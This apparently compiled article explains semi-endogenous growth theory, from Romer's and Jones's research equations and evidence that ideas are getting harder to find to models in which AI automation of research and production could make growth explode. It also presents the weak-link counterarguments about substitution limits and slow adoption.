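# Semi-endogenous growth theory and the case that automating research yields explosive growth

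## How ideas and researchers produce growth

Semi-endogenous growth theory is a branch of macroeconomics that attributes the long rise in living standards to new ideas, meaning the better ways of doing things that researchers discover. In the theory, each further improvement takes more research than the one before, so steady growth needs a research workforce that keeps growing. Economists developed the theory to explain growth in rich countries such as the United States, where income per person has risen by about 2 percent a year for a century and a half. The theory is now also applied to artificial intelligence, because its equations allow for growth far faster than any on record if AI could do the work of researchers.

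### Why ideas differ from machines

Semi-endogenous growth theory corrects an older theory from Romer (1990), *Endogenous Technological Change*, which began from a difference between ideas and most other goods. A machine is rival, meaning that one worker cannot use it while another is using it, whereas an idea is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without using it up. A country needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but, as Jones (2022) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, someone has to write the code for a spreadsheet program only once. Skills are rival, like machines. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, and the skill is lost when that person dies, whereas a blueprint or a theorem can outlive whoever produced it.

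Romer's example is a firm that makes disk drives. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 of them a year. The firm can double its output by adding a second factory and another 100 workers, without designing the drive again. If the engineers had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make, then doubling everything, including design work, would triple the total storage produced, because the firm would make twice as many drives and each would hold 50% more.

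Let F(A, X) be the output from a stock of ideas A and a bundle X of capital and labour. An identical second factory can use the same ideas, so doubling capital and labour doubles output, and F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). If better ideas raise output, then F(2A, 2X) must be greater than 2F(A, X), which economists call increasing returns to scale. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than ideas per person, whereas with machines it depends on the number per person.

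Increasing returns also conflict with the textbook model of competition. If competition drove the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, the firm's revenue would just cover the factory and the wages, leaving nothing for the engineers. Romer therefore gave inventors some market power in his model. Firms do research for profit. A patent stops rivals from making the product, but anyone may read the patent and learn from it.

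### From Romer's equation to Jones's

That common property enters Romer's equation for research:

dA/dt = δ·L·A

Here dA/dt is the flow of new ideas, L is the amount of research input and δ is a constant that sets how productive research is. Romer measures research input by human capital (education and training), but a count of researchers will do. A appears on the right-hand side because researchers build on what others have found. Romer argues that this is why an engineer today gets more done than an equally educated one a century ago. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas as δ·L, so growth is proportional to the number of researchers. If a million researchers produce growth of 1 percent a year, two million produce 2 percent a year forever.

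Romer acknowledged how much his model depends on that A. Because the flow of ideas rises in proportion to the stock, growth can continue at a constant rate indefinitely, and he described unbounded growth as "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If research productivity failed to keep pace with A, growth would slow. Romer considered whether it does keep pace an empirical question, and in 1990 he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

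Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies already contradicted models with a scale effect, in which more researchers bring permanently faster growth. Research had expanded in those economies, but growth had not sped up. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, report that the number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose 3.4-fold from 1981 to the mid-2010s. Under Romer's equation, technology growth that began at 1 percent a year should have reached 3.4 percent over that period. In the United States, however, the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) was flat or falling. TFP is output per unit of combined capital and labour, and is the usual measure of technology.

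Jones kept nonrivalry and increasing returns and changed the research equation. In the notation common today it reads:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures the returns to parallel research, meaning the percentage rise in the flow of new ideas when 1 percent more researchers work at the same time. It may be below 1 because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures the difficulty of finding ideas, or how strongly past progress slows further progress. Romer's equation is the special case β = 0, λ = 1. Jones often writes φ for 1−β. If β is between 0 and 1, φ is positive, and past discoveries still help researchers add to the stock of ideas, though not enough to maintain its percentage growth rate. If β is above 1, φ is negative, and even a fixed absolute improvement gets harder as knowledge accumulates.

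Steady growth now takes a few lines to derive. Divide by A, and the growth rate of technology is

g = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

For g to stay constant, L^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. A quantity raised to a power grows at that power times its own growth rate, so the condition is λ × (growth of L) = β × g. Rearranged:

g = (λ/β) × (growth of L) = r × (growth of L)

The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research, the percentage by which 1 percent more research input eventually raises technology. If r = 0.32, TFP grows by 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3 percent a year, when research input grows by 4 percent a year, and by about 0.3 percent when input grows by 1 percent. TFP growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, not on how many there are.

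An economy moves between such paths slowly. When technology is growing faster than the rate given by the formula, A^β grows faster than L^λ and technology growth slows; when it is growing more slowly than that rate, its growth picks up. Jones gives an expression for how long this takes. With λ = 1 and r = 0.32, if the growth of research input drops from 4 percent to 1 percent and stays there, TFP growth takes about 22 years to fall halfway from 1.3 to 0.3 percent. Growth can therefore stay well above its long-run rate for decades.

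If a government permanently doubles the share of the population working in research, the growth rate in Romer's model also doubles permanently. In Jones's model, growth jumps and then falls back to its old rate, leaving technology about 25 percent above the path it would otherwise have followed (2 to the power 0.32 is 1.25). Jones's model is called "semi-endogenous" because growth comes from research that people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on things outside the model, population growth above all. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reviewed a range of models built on nonrival ideas and found that population size generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

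The growth rate of L in the formula should be that of research effort across all the countries that produce ideas, not of one country's population, because a country like Luxembourg gets most of its ideas from elsewhere. Jones attributes only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950 to population growth. He attributes the rest to more schooling, a better match of people to jobs and a rising share of people doing research, both in the United States and worldwide. But the share of people in research cannot pass 100 percent. Jones argues that schooling has a similar limit, because if every researcher has 20 years of it, each is more productive than an unschooled worker by a fixed amount that does not compound. Once these sources run out, growth in the number of researchers is the only source of growth left in the theory.

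### Are ideas getting harder to find?

All of this depends on β being above zero. The mismatch between the number of researchers and growth suggests that it is, but the same mismatch could also arise in a whole economy if researchers had spread across more and more products while research on each one stayed as productive as ever. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) therefore examines individual industries, products and firms as well as the aggregate.

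In most cases, they measured research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. They usually calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired. If Romer's equation were right, research productivity would stay constant. If it falls, the speed of the fall gives an estimate of β, because with λ = 1 research productivity declines at β times the rate at which technology improves.

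Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, growing some 35 percent a year. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did at the start. But β is only about 0.2, lower than in any of the other main cases, because β measures the decline in research productivity relative to the amount of progress, which was enormous for chips. β is many times higher for corn, because American yields only roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing a little over 1 percent a year, while research spending rose steeply.

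For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs that the American regulator approved each year. The count shows little trend from 1970 on, while research effort grew by 6 percent a year. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but a run of approvals afterwards reduced the overall decline to a factor of 5 by 2014. They gave this result little weight because the count treats minor and major drugs alike. For cancer and heart disease, they compared falling death rates with the number of scientific publications on each disease. Jones reports that the estimates of β are positive there too.

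This method may overcount researchers. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, and graduate wages would then understate the cost of a researcher of constant quality. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with wages growing 1 percentage point a year faster, which makes the declines milder. The table gives these adjusted figures. Where it shows two numbers for a crop, they come from two measures of research spending on that crop.

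| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β (with λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| Semiconductor industry TFP | 1975–2011 | −4.6% | 0.3 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −8.9% / −5.2% | 6.4 / 3.8 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −6.3% / −3.4% | 5.5 / 2.9 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −5.1% / −2.3% | 5.7 / 2.6 |
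| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −2.4% / +2.3% | 1.8 / −1.7 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −2.5% | not estimated |
| US firms (four measures) | three decades | −3.4% to −13.5% | 0.8 to 1.7 |

Research productivity falls everywhere in the table except on one of the two measures for cotton. β ranges from 0.2 to above 6, so no single "difficulty of ideas" holds across technologies. Part of the spread comes from units, because doubling the transistors per chip is not the same amount of economic progress as doubling the corn per acre.

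For the whole economy, the usual estimate of β is about 3 if λ = 1, which makes r about a third; the 0.32 in the worked example corresponds to β = 3.1. If λ is 3/4 instead, the same data give β of about 2, and r hardly changes. Historical data constrain the ratio r much more than either exponent separately.

Others have found the same decline elsewhere. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the firm-level analysis for China and Germany with three decades of data and concluded that diminishing returns to research occur worldwide. Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, studied an industry group where TFP growth fell to near zero between 2010 and 2022. Firms there had been spending more on research, but Lashkari and Pearce estimate that a given percentage increase in spending raised productivity more in the earlier years than over the whole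 period.

The nature of the decline is less settled. Ideas may be getting harder to find, or researchers may come up with them as readily as before while each idea does less for output, as the title of one dissenting paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, suggests. The research equation cannot separate the two readings when A stands for measured TFP, because an idea that adds nothing to productivity does not raise A. Either way, a given rate of growth takes more and more research.

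### What happens when the researchers run out

If steady growth needs ever more researchers, and researchers come from the population, then steady growth depends on birth rates. A population holds steady when women have slightly more than two children on average. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, cites United Nations figures from 2019 of 1.3 for Italy and Spain, 1.4 for Japan, 1.8 for the United States, and 1.7 for both China and the average rich country. Growth models had nearly always assumed a constant or rising population, and Jones worked out what they imply for a falling one.

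In the milder case of a constant population, new ideas keep coming and living standards rise without limit, but ever more slowly. If β = 3 and technology initially grows by 1 percent a year, then after a century of constant research input, growth has fallen to 0.25 percent a year and technology is about 59 percent better than at the start. Steady growth of 1 percent would have made it 2.7 times as good. This slowdown does not occur in Romer's model or in some later rivals to Jones's theory.

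With a falling population there is a ceiling. When the number of researchers shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, all the research that anyone will ever do adds up to a finite amount, and technology approaches a finite level:

A* = A₀·(1 + β·g₀/(λ·η))^(1/β)

Here A₀ and g₀ are today's technology and its growth rate, and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. If both rates are 1 percent a year, income per person levels off between 60 and 90 percent above today's, depending on the pair of estimates used for β and λ, while the population shrinks towards zero. In Romer's model, income levels off at about 2.7 times today's, because growth there is also proportional to the number of researchers, which is falling to zero. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, and finds that in a version where people choose how many children to have, even a planner who wants the best outcome can end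 up there after waiting too long to act.

These projections span centuries and come from a very simple model, and birth rates could recover. But in the theory, only additional research input can keep growth from fading. Apart from births, Jones discusses two sources of that input. One is the talented people whom poverty or discrimination has kept out of research, for instance in China and India and among women. This supply is large but finite. The other is machines that replace people in producing ideas.

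## The case that automated research makes growth explode

Machines that do research differ from human researchers in that research can make more of them, which matters a great deal to the theory. A more efficient program lets the same chips do the work of more researchers, and those researchers can look for further improvements. Higher output also pays for more chips, whereas in rich countries it has not led people to have more children.

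### The loop in software alone

Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software and that the number of chips stays fixed. Let S be the quality of the software, measured by how much research a given chip can do with it. Doubling S then doubles the AI research workforce, so S can take the place of L in the research equation:

dS/dt ∝ S^λ · S^(1−β) = S^(1+λ−β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by S gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, which means r is above 1. When r is above 1, a 1 percent improvement in software adds 1 percent to the research workforce, which eventually produces more than another 1 percent of improvement. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant, and if r is below 1, software keeps improving but its growth rate falls.

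Suppose λ = 1 and software starts at a quality of 1, initially improving at a rate of 100 percent a year. If β = 0.5, then S = 1/(1 − t/2)², where t is the time in years. Software is 4 times as good after one year, 16 times after eighteen months and 64 times after twenty-one months, and S approaches infinity as t approaches two years. If β = 2, the two powers of S cancel and quality grows linearly, with S = 1 + t. Software is then ten times as good after nine years, and its growth rate has fallen to 10 percent a year.

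The first case is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level already reached, so that the equation gives an infinite level at a finite date. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before that date. It still implies that software will improve faster and faster until some factor outside the equation slows it.

Growth may not explode soon even if r is above 1. With λ = 1 and β below 1, the formula predicts that the level of software becomes infinite after 1/((1−β)·g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. If β = 0.95 and software starts out improving by 2 percent a year, that takes 1,000 years.

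### What counts as explosive

Economists use "explosive growth" to mean either growth that accelerates or growth that is very fast. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) distinguish two kinds of acceleration. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output remains finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

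Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, instead calls growth explosive when world output grows more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30 percent the world economy doubles in under three years, compared with 23 years at 3 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the same threshold but measure growth from the highest output of any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

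An economy could pass Davidson's threshold and then grow at a constant 30 percent a year, with no singularity. It could also follow a hyperbolic path and stay below 30 percent for centuries. Output may also be a poor measure of technology. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technological development could speed up by many orders of magnitude while measured real GDP growth changed little.

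### The loop through output

Research on software is a small part of the economy, and the number of chips is not fixed. To include investment, let K be the stock of capital, including the computers that do research, and let f be the automation share, meaning the fraction of research tasks that machines perform. With a constant number of people, output Y and technology A follow

Y ∝ A·K^α

dA/dt ∝ K^(λf)·A^(1−β)

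Here α is the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more capital, with technology and the workforce unchanged. It is about 0.4 today and rises towards 1 as machines take over production tasks from people.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of this literature, give a quick way to see when the loop explodes. If people invest a steady share of output, capital grows roughly in line with output, so K ∝ A·K^α. Solving for K gives K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). Putting that into the second equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λf/(1−α) − β). It rises with A if

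r·f > 1 − α

The right-hand side measures how much production still depends on people. As machines take over more of production, growth can explode with a lower return to research.

Aghion and colleagues stated this condition in 2017, in different symbols, but their proof contained an error, which Trammell found and corrected. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) then gave a shorter proof, produced by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The proof replaces K with k = K^(1−α) and A with a = A^β. Each new variable increases at a rate proportional to a power of the other, with exponents 1/β and λf/(1−α). The product of these exponents is r·f/(1−α), and if it is above 1, both variables reach infinity at a finite date. Depreciation does not change the condition, because the feedback eventually outweighs it.

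In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research. If β is also one half and λ = 1, then r = 2 and r·f = 1, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the economy reaches a singularity without complete automation. In another example, machines do all the research and people do all the production. Then f = 1 and α = 0, so r has to be above 1 for a singularity, just as it does for software alone.

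For the whole economy, r is only about a third, which is why Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone might not produce explosive growth. In their simplest version, it raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third to half of the population growth rate. Growth could still boom before settling at that rate. They estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If AI software became as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia chips has been doubling about every ten months.

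The return to research could also be higher for machines than for people. Human researchers are separate brains that communicate slowly, so adding more of them brings diminishing returns that one large, well-connected system might avoid. The expansion of research has also probably drawn in less able people, whereas a laboratory can copy its best AI model as often as it likes. An estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that removes the effect of this decline in ability puts r at about 3/5. That is enough for an explosion if α is above 0.4, and today's α is right at that threshold.

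If machines can do everything in production, α is 1 and the right-hand side of the condition is zero. Any positive return to research is then enough to meet it, however hard ideas are to find. Even without automated research, full automation of production leads to a Type I explosion as long as technology keeps improving. Output is then A·K, and its growth rate is g + s·A − δ_K, where g is the growth rate of technology, s is the share of output that people invest and δ_K is the rate at which machines wear out. The growth rate rises with A because better technology lets machines build more machines each year.

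These results assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so a large enough quantity of one task can make up for a shortage of another. They also require more than an explosion in software. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves its own intelligence without limit while physical tasks remain essential. In that case, output explodes only if the AI can also speed up innovation in the physical tasks.

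### Why a low return to research may be enough

When machines do all the research, the condition simplifies to r + α > 1. Erdil and Besiroglu apply it to an economy in which AI can substitute for people in all work, so investment can expand the workforce. With r = 0.32, growth is hyperbolic if α is above 0.68. If AI can replace people throughout production, α should be close to 1, for the same reason that Romer's second factory doubles output. Even a small contribution from new ideas then produces increasing returns, as Besiroglu explains in the Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*.

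This argument depends heavily on automating production as well as research, because 0.68 is well above today's 0.4. By the same formula, if AI did all the research and r stayed at 0.32, growth would explode only if AI also took over nearly half the work people now do to produce goods and services.

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument does not depend on new ideas. At the hardware prices they use, enough computing power to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI software used that power as efficiently as the brain does, and each AI worker were as productive as the average American, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output could grow by more than 30 percent a year by adding only AI workers and equipment. Growth would be explosive in Davidson's sense but would settle at a constant rate. The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker, but a delay of a few years before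 investments pay off would lower the growth rate only slightly. They add a third possibility, in which AI automates so many tasks in a short period that output grows very fast until it reaches a new level.

Even if land and natural resources kept growth from accelerating, growth could still be fast. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of output below 5 percent. If that share stays at 5 percent, machines account for the other 95, and technology grows at a constant 1 percent a year, output grows by about 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when capital's share is a third. Automating research as well would restore hyperbolic growth, and with α = 0.95 and r = 0.32, machines would need to do only about 16 percent of the research. These calculations assume that resources are replaceable at the margin, and Trammell and Korinek accept that a harder limit would eventually slow growth.

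### How likely, and how soon

Davidson asked whether the economic evidence gives good reason to dismiss explosive growth before 2100, and concluded that it does not. He found the same feedback through ideas and capital in a wide range of growth models once machines could replace labour. He also argued, without relying on any model, that growth has sped up greatly over history, so 120 years of steady growth is not enough to rule out another increase.

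In the most comprehensive expert survey that Davidson found, every respondent thought it 90 percent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average up to 2100. But the survey did not ask about explosive growth or prompt the experts to consider advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth this century a 30 percent probability if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. He also considered stagnation highly plausible, because population growth is slowing.

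Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at "about even". Their estimate includes the chance that the technology never arrives, whereas Davidson's assumes that it does arrive. Both estimates are judgements made after weighing models against objections. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against high confidence because the models are being applied to an economy far outside the range in which anyone has tested them.

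Forecasting growth year by year also requires assumptions about investment and how AI improves. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, the research institute where Erdil and Besiroglu also worked, combines these assumptions with semi-endogenous growth. Spending on chips and on hardware and software research increases "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can perform a larger share of tasks and do each one more cheaply. Output rises, and some of it goes back into AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of consumption over time, while adjustment costs limit how fast the economy can build chip factories and other capital.

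Trammell and Korinek cite *GATE* as one of the models in which AI could take over nearly all research within several years, followed by rapid economic growth. They note that such models have speculative elements. In the basic version of *GATE*, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop, which encourages early investment; an optional setting adds uncertainty and allows for slower spending. The model also leaves out shortages of training data and assumes that the economy never creates new kinds of tasks. However, it also leaves out all technological progress unrelated to AI, which lowers its growth estimates.

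### A condition for the whole economy

The earlier results treat research as a single activity, or look at software on its own. In practice AI may automate programming long before it automates chip design or medicine, and progress in one field helps the others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model these links as a network. They find that growth accelerates without limit, which is their meaning of "explosive", if

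f_Y + r_S·f_S + r_H·f_H + r_A·f_A/(1−α) > 1

The four automation shares cover the production of goods and services (f_Y), research on AI software (f_S), research on chips (f_H) and all other research (f_A). Each r is the return to research in the corresponding field.

Each term comes from tracing the effects of a 1 percent increase in AI labour, which is the number of chips times their quality times the quality of the software. AI labour does a share f_S of the tasks in software research, so research input rises by f_S percent and software eventually improves by r_S·f_S percent. Chip quality rises by r_H·f_H percent in the same way. Other research raises general technology by r_A·f_A percent. This raises output, which pays for more capital and raises output further, for a total increase of r_A·f_A/(1−α) percent. Using the extra AI labour directly in production eventually raises output by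 f_Y percent, once the resulting investment is included. These increases in output pay for equal percentage increases in the number of chips. The sum of the terms is therefore the percentage increase in AI labour that the original 1 percent generates. If it is above 1, each round of the loop produces a larger increase than the last.

Davidson and colleagues set r_S at about 1, r_H at 5 and r_A at 0.32, with a labour share (1−α) of 0.6. The value for chips is the inverse of the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for chip density. The table gives each sector's contribution and how far AI would have to automate that sector alone for the sum to reach 1.

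| Sector | Return to research | Contribution if fully automated | Automation share at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | – | 1 | 100% |
| AI software research | about 1 | about 1 | about 100% |
| Chip research | 5 | 5 | 20% |
| All other research | 0.32 | 0.53 | none is enough |

If AI automates every sector equally, growth becomes explosive at 13 percent automation, because the four contributions add up to about 7.5. Chip research accounts for two thirds of that total. If its return were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would be 28 percent. The 13 percent figure therefore depends heavily on chip research staying as productive as it has been, although even 28 percent is far from full automation.

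Crossing the threshold does not determine how quickly growth rises, so Davidson and colleagues also simulated the economy, calibrating it to recent trends in AI progress. When AI performs all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. They use "singularity" to mean growth above 200 percent a year, enough to more than triple output in a year, rather than infinite output.

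Fully automating software research alone brings the sum to about 1, and the 5 percent automation elsewhere raises it to about 1.33, mostly through chip research. The sum falls below 1 if r_S is below about 0.67. The simulation also shortens the time to the singularity by assuming unrealistically high rates of investment and leaving out weak links, which are essential tasks that improve slowly and hold back everything else. Davidson and colleagues find that the result still holds with weak links if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The six years are better read as an illustration of how strong the loops could be than as a forecast, because they begin only once AI can do all software research.

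### Wages and risk

Explosive growth in output need not raise wages. Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled a transition in which machines eventually perform every task. According to Trammell and Korinek's summary, wages in their model first rise, then fall, and stagnate at a low level once machines can fully replace people.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much risk of human extinction such growth could justify. The answer depends largely on how quickly the value of additional consumption falls as people get richer. If it falls fast enough, even infinite consumption is worth only a finite amount and justifies only a limited risk.

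## The case that growth will rise slowly or modestly

Economists who expect slower growth mostly accept the math of these feedback loops, but they doubt that machines will take over enough tasks soon enough for the loops to matter much in the coming decades. Their main argument is that growth is limited by weak links, the essential tasks that improve slowly.

### Why abundance in one task adds so little

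In the 1960s, William Baumol described one version of the problem, now called Baumol's cost disease. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' pay has to keep up with pay in factories that have become far more productive, so haircuts become more expensive relative to factory goods. As a rising share of spending goes to sectors where productivity improves slowly, the growth of the whole economy moves towards the growth rate of its slowest sectors.

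Michael Kremer added another version in 1993, the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the qualities of a product's tasks multiply, so one badly done task out of 20 ruins the product even if the other 19 are done perfectly.

Computers seem to fit the pattern. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which calculation to run. Computers' share of income in American business has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. Their prices dropped faster than their use grew, as expected if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1.

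A short formula shows how much σ matters. Suppose AI performs some tasks infinitely well, and those tasks now account for a share s of all costs. With today's output set at 1, each task contributes its cost share to a sum that equals Y^((σ−1)/σ). When σ is below 1 that exponent is negative, so a task in infinite supply contributes nothing and the sum falls to 1−s. Solving for Y gives

Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

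Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. At σ = 0.5, infinitely good software would raise output by about 2 percent. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, accounts for perhaps a third of GDP, and performing all of it infinitely well would raise output by 50 percent. The gain would be only 19 percent at σ = 0.3, but output would more than triple at σ = 0.75 and become infinite at σ = 1.

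Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, prefer a value of 0.3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They rely on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Because firms can also move whole tasks from people to machines, capital and labour are easier to substitute for each other than tasks are, so σ should be lower than those estimates. This evidence is indirect, and the predicted growth depends heavily on σ.

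The formula also treats everyone displaced by AI as idle. If the displaced cognitive workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the labour on those tasks would double, and at σ = 0.5 total output would double instead of rising by half. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) find a similar effect within a single job, where automating some tasks gives the worker more time for the rest.

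### What past automation did for growth

Jones and Tonetti test the weak-link view against American history. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine becomes cheaper than a person. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would. TFP growth therefore equals capital's share of income times the difference between machines' and people's rates of improvement, plus a baseline that covers people's own improvement and all other sources.

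For American private business from 1950 to 2023, they put the baseline at most at −0.1 percent a year and the gap at least at 3.6 percentage points. With an average capital share of 0.35, these figures reproduce the actual TFP growth of about 1.2 percent a year. If firms had used machines only on the tasks that machines already did in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of that growth, however good those machines became.

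To get these numbers, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when machines took over each task, but official statistics don't record this. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that had been essential throughout the period and estimate how far machines performed each one in each decade. It estimated that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and the results are sensitive to it. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

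They then let automation and research speed each other up, and simulate the future twice. When AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. With r at a third, this economy's feedback is 0.95, and an explosion requires feedback above 1. Growth is heading for 19 percent a year, but it approaches that rate extremely slowly. The next 75 years look the same whether machines eventually do every task or only 97 percent of them.

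In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. These figures come from the March 2026 version of their paper. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk show a later run of this simulation in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The starting rate of 4.2 percent is already twice the recent American rate, so the simulation is more a description of a different economy than a forecast for the current one.

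### Weak links inside research

Research also has weak links. In his talk *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) calls research and development arguably the most important channel for AI's economic effects. But in a 2025 paper, as Charles Jones and Tonetti summarise it, he suggests that bottlenecks may limit growth even when AI automates research.

Suppose AI became infinitely productive at the tasks that now make up half the cost of research. With σ = 0.5, the formula above implies that effective research input would double. With r = 0.32, that would raise technology only about 25 percent above its old path. Progress would then be limited by the remaining tasks, such as choosing hypotheses and waiting for trials to finish.

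### Can automation outrun the weak links?

In all of these calculations, leaving some tasks to people prevents explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues reply that growth can still explode if automation keeps pace with the growing supply of AI labour.

Suppose AI labour is spread evenly over the tasks it can do and human labour over the rest. As AI labour grows, the output of the human tasks becomes relatively scarcer unless the same people have fewer tasks to cover. If AI labour grows by a factor x each year relative to human labour, the ratio of human-only to automated tasks must fall each year to x^(−(1−σ)) of its previous value to keep the human bottleneck from getting worse. With σ = 0.5 and AI labour doubling yearly, that is 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, so the ratio has to fall by about 29 percent a year. At σ = 0.3 it has to fall by 38 percent.

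At the 29 percent pace, an AI that starts by performing 20 percent of tasks would have to perform half of them after four years and 89 percent after ten. Jones and Tonetti's data imply that the same ratio, for machines of all kinds, fell by only about 3 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Keeping pace would therefore require a sharp break with the past, although machines also multiplied more slowly then than AI labour would in this example.

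A single essential task that AI can never do eventually stops the explosion, because the ratio cannot keep falling, but output may grow a lot first. If tasks worth 5 percent of costs stay human and machines do the rest infinitely well, output still rises 20-fold at σ = 0.5, though only 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. An economy could grow explosively for years before reaching such a ceiling.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about dates. Jones and Tonetti expect that people will still be doing work such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night for decades. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to them, predicts robots that match a typical person at general labour by around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It argues that σ no longer matters much once machines do the remaining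 essential work, because the weak links are no longer human. The logic is sound, but the date depends on the hope that progress in robotics will follow the rapid progress on cognitive tests.

### Small savings and slow adoption

Low estimates for the next decade can be calculated with Hulten's theorem, without a simulation. This standard result in economics implies that a small fall in the cost of a task raises productivity by that fall times the task's share of spending. For example, a 30 percent saving on tasks worth 5 percent of GDP raises productivity by about 1.5 percent. Daron Acemoglu took this approach in 2024 and, according to Jones and Tonetti, found that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points.

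Over ten years, the two estimates come to roughly 1 percent and 7 percent. Both depend on guesses about which tasks AI will do and how much it will save on each, and a more capable AI would change both the tasks and the savings. The theorem is exact only for small changes. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use exact solutions instead because the approximation may fail when the gains are large.

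The history of earlier inventions provides a rougher argument for expecting growth to rise slowly. Electricity, engines and the internet all transformed the American economy, yet income per person kept growing by about 2 percent a year. Charles Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the latest of them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, takes this as a strong reason to expect modest effects at first. However, none of those earlier inventions could replace researchers in all of their work, so the record is weaker evidence about the effects of an AI that can.

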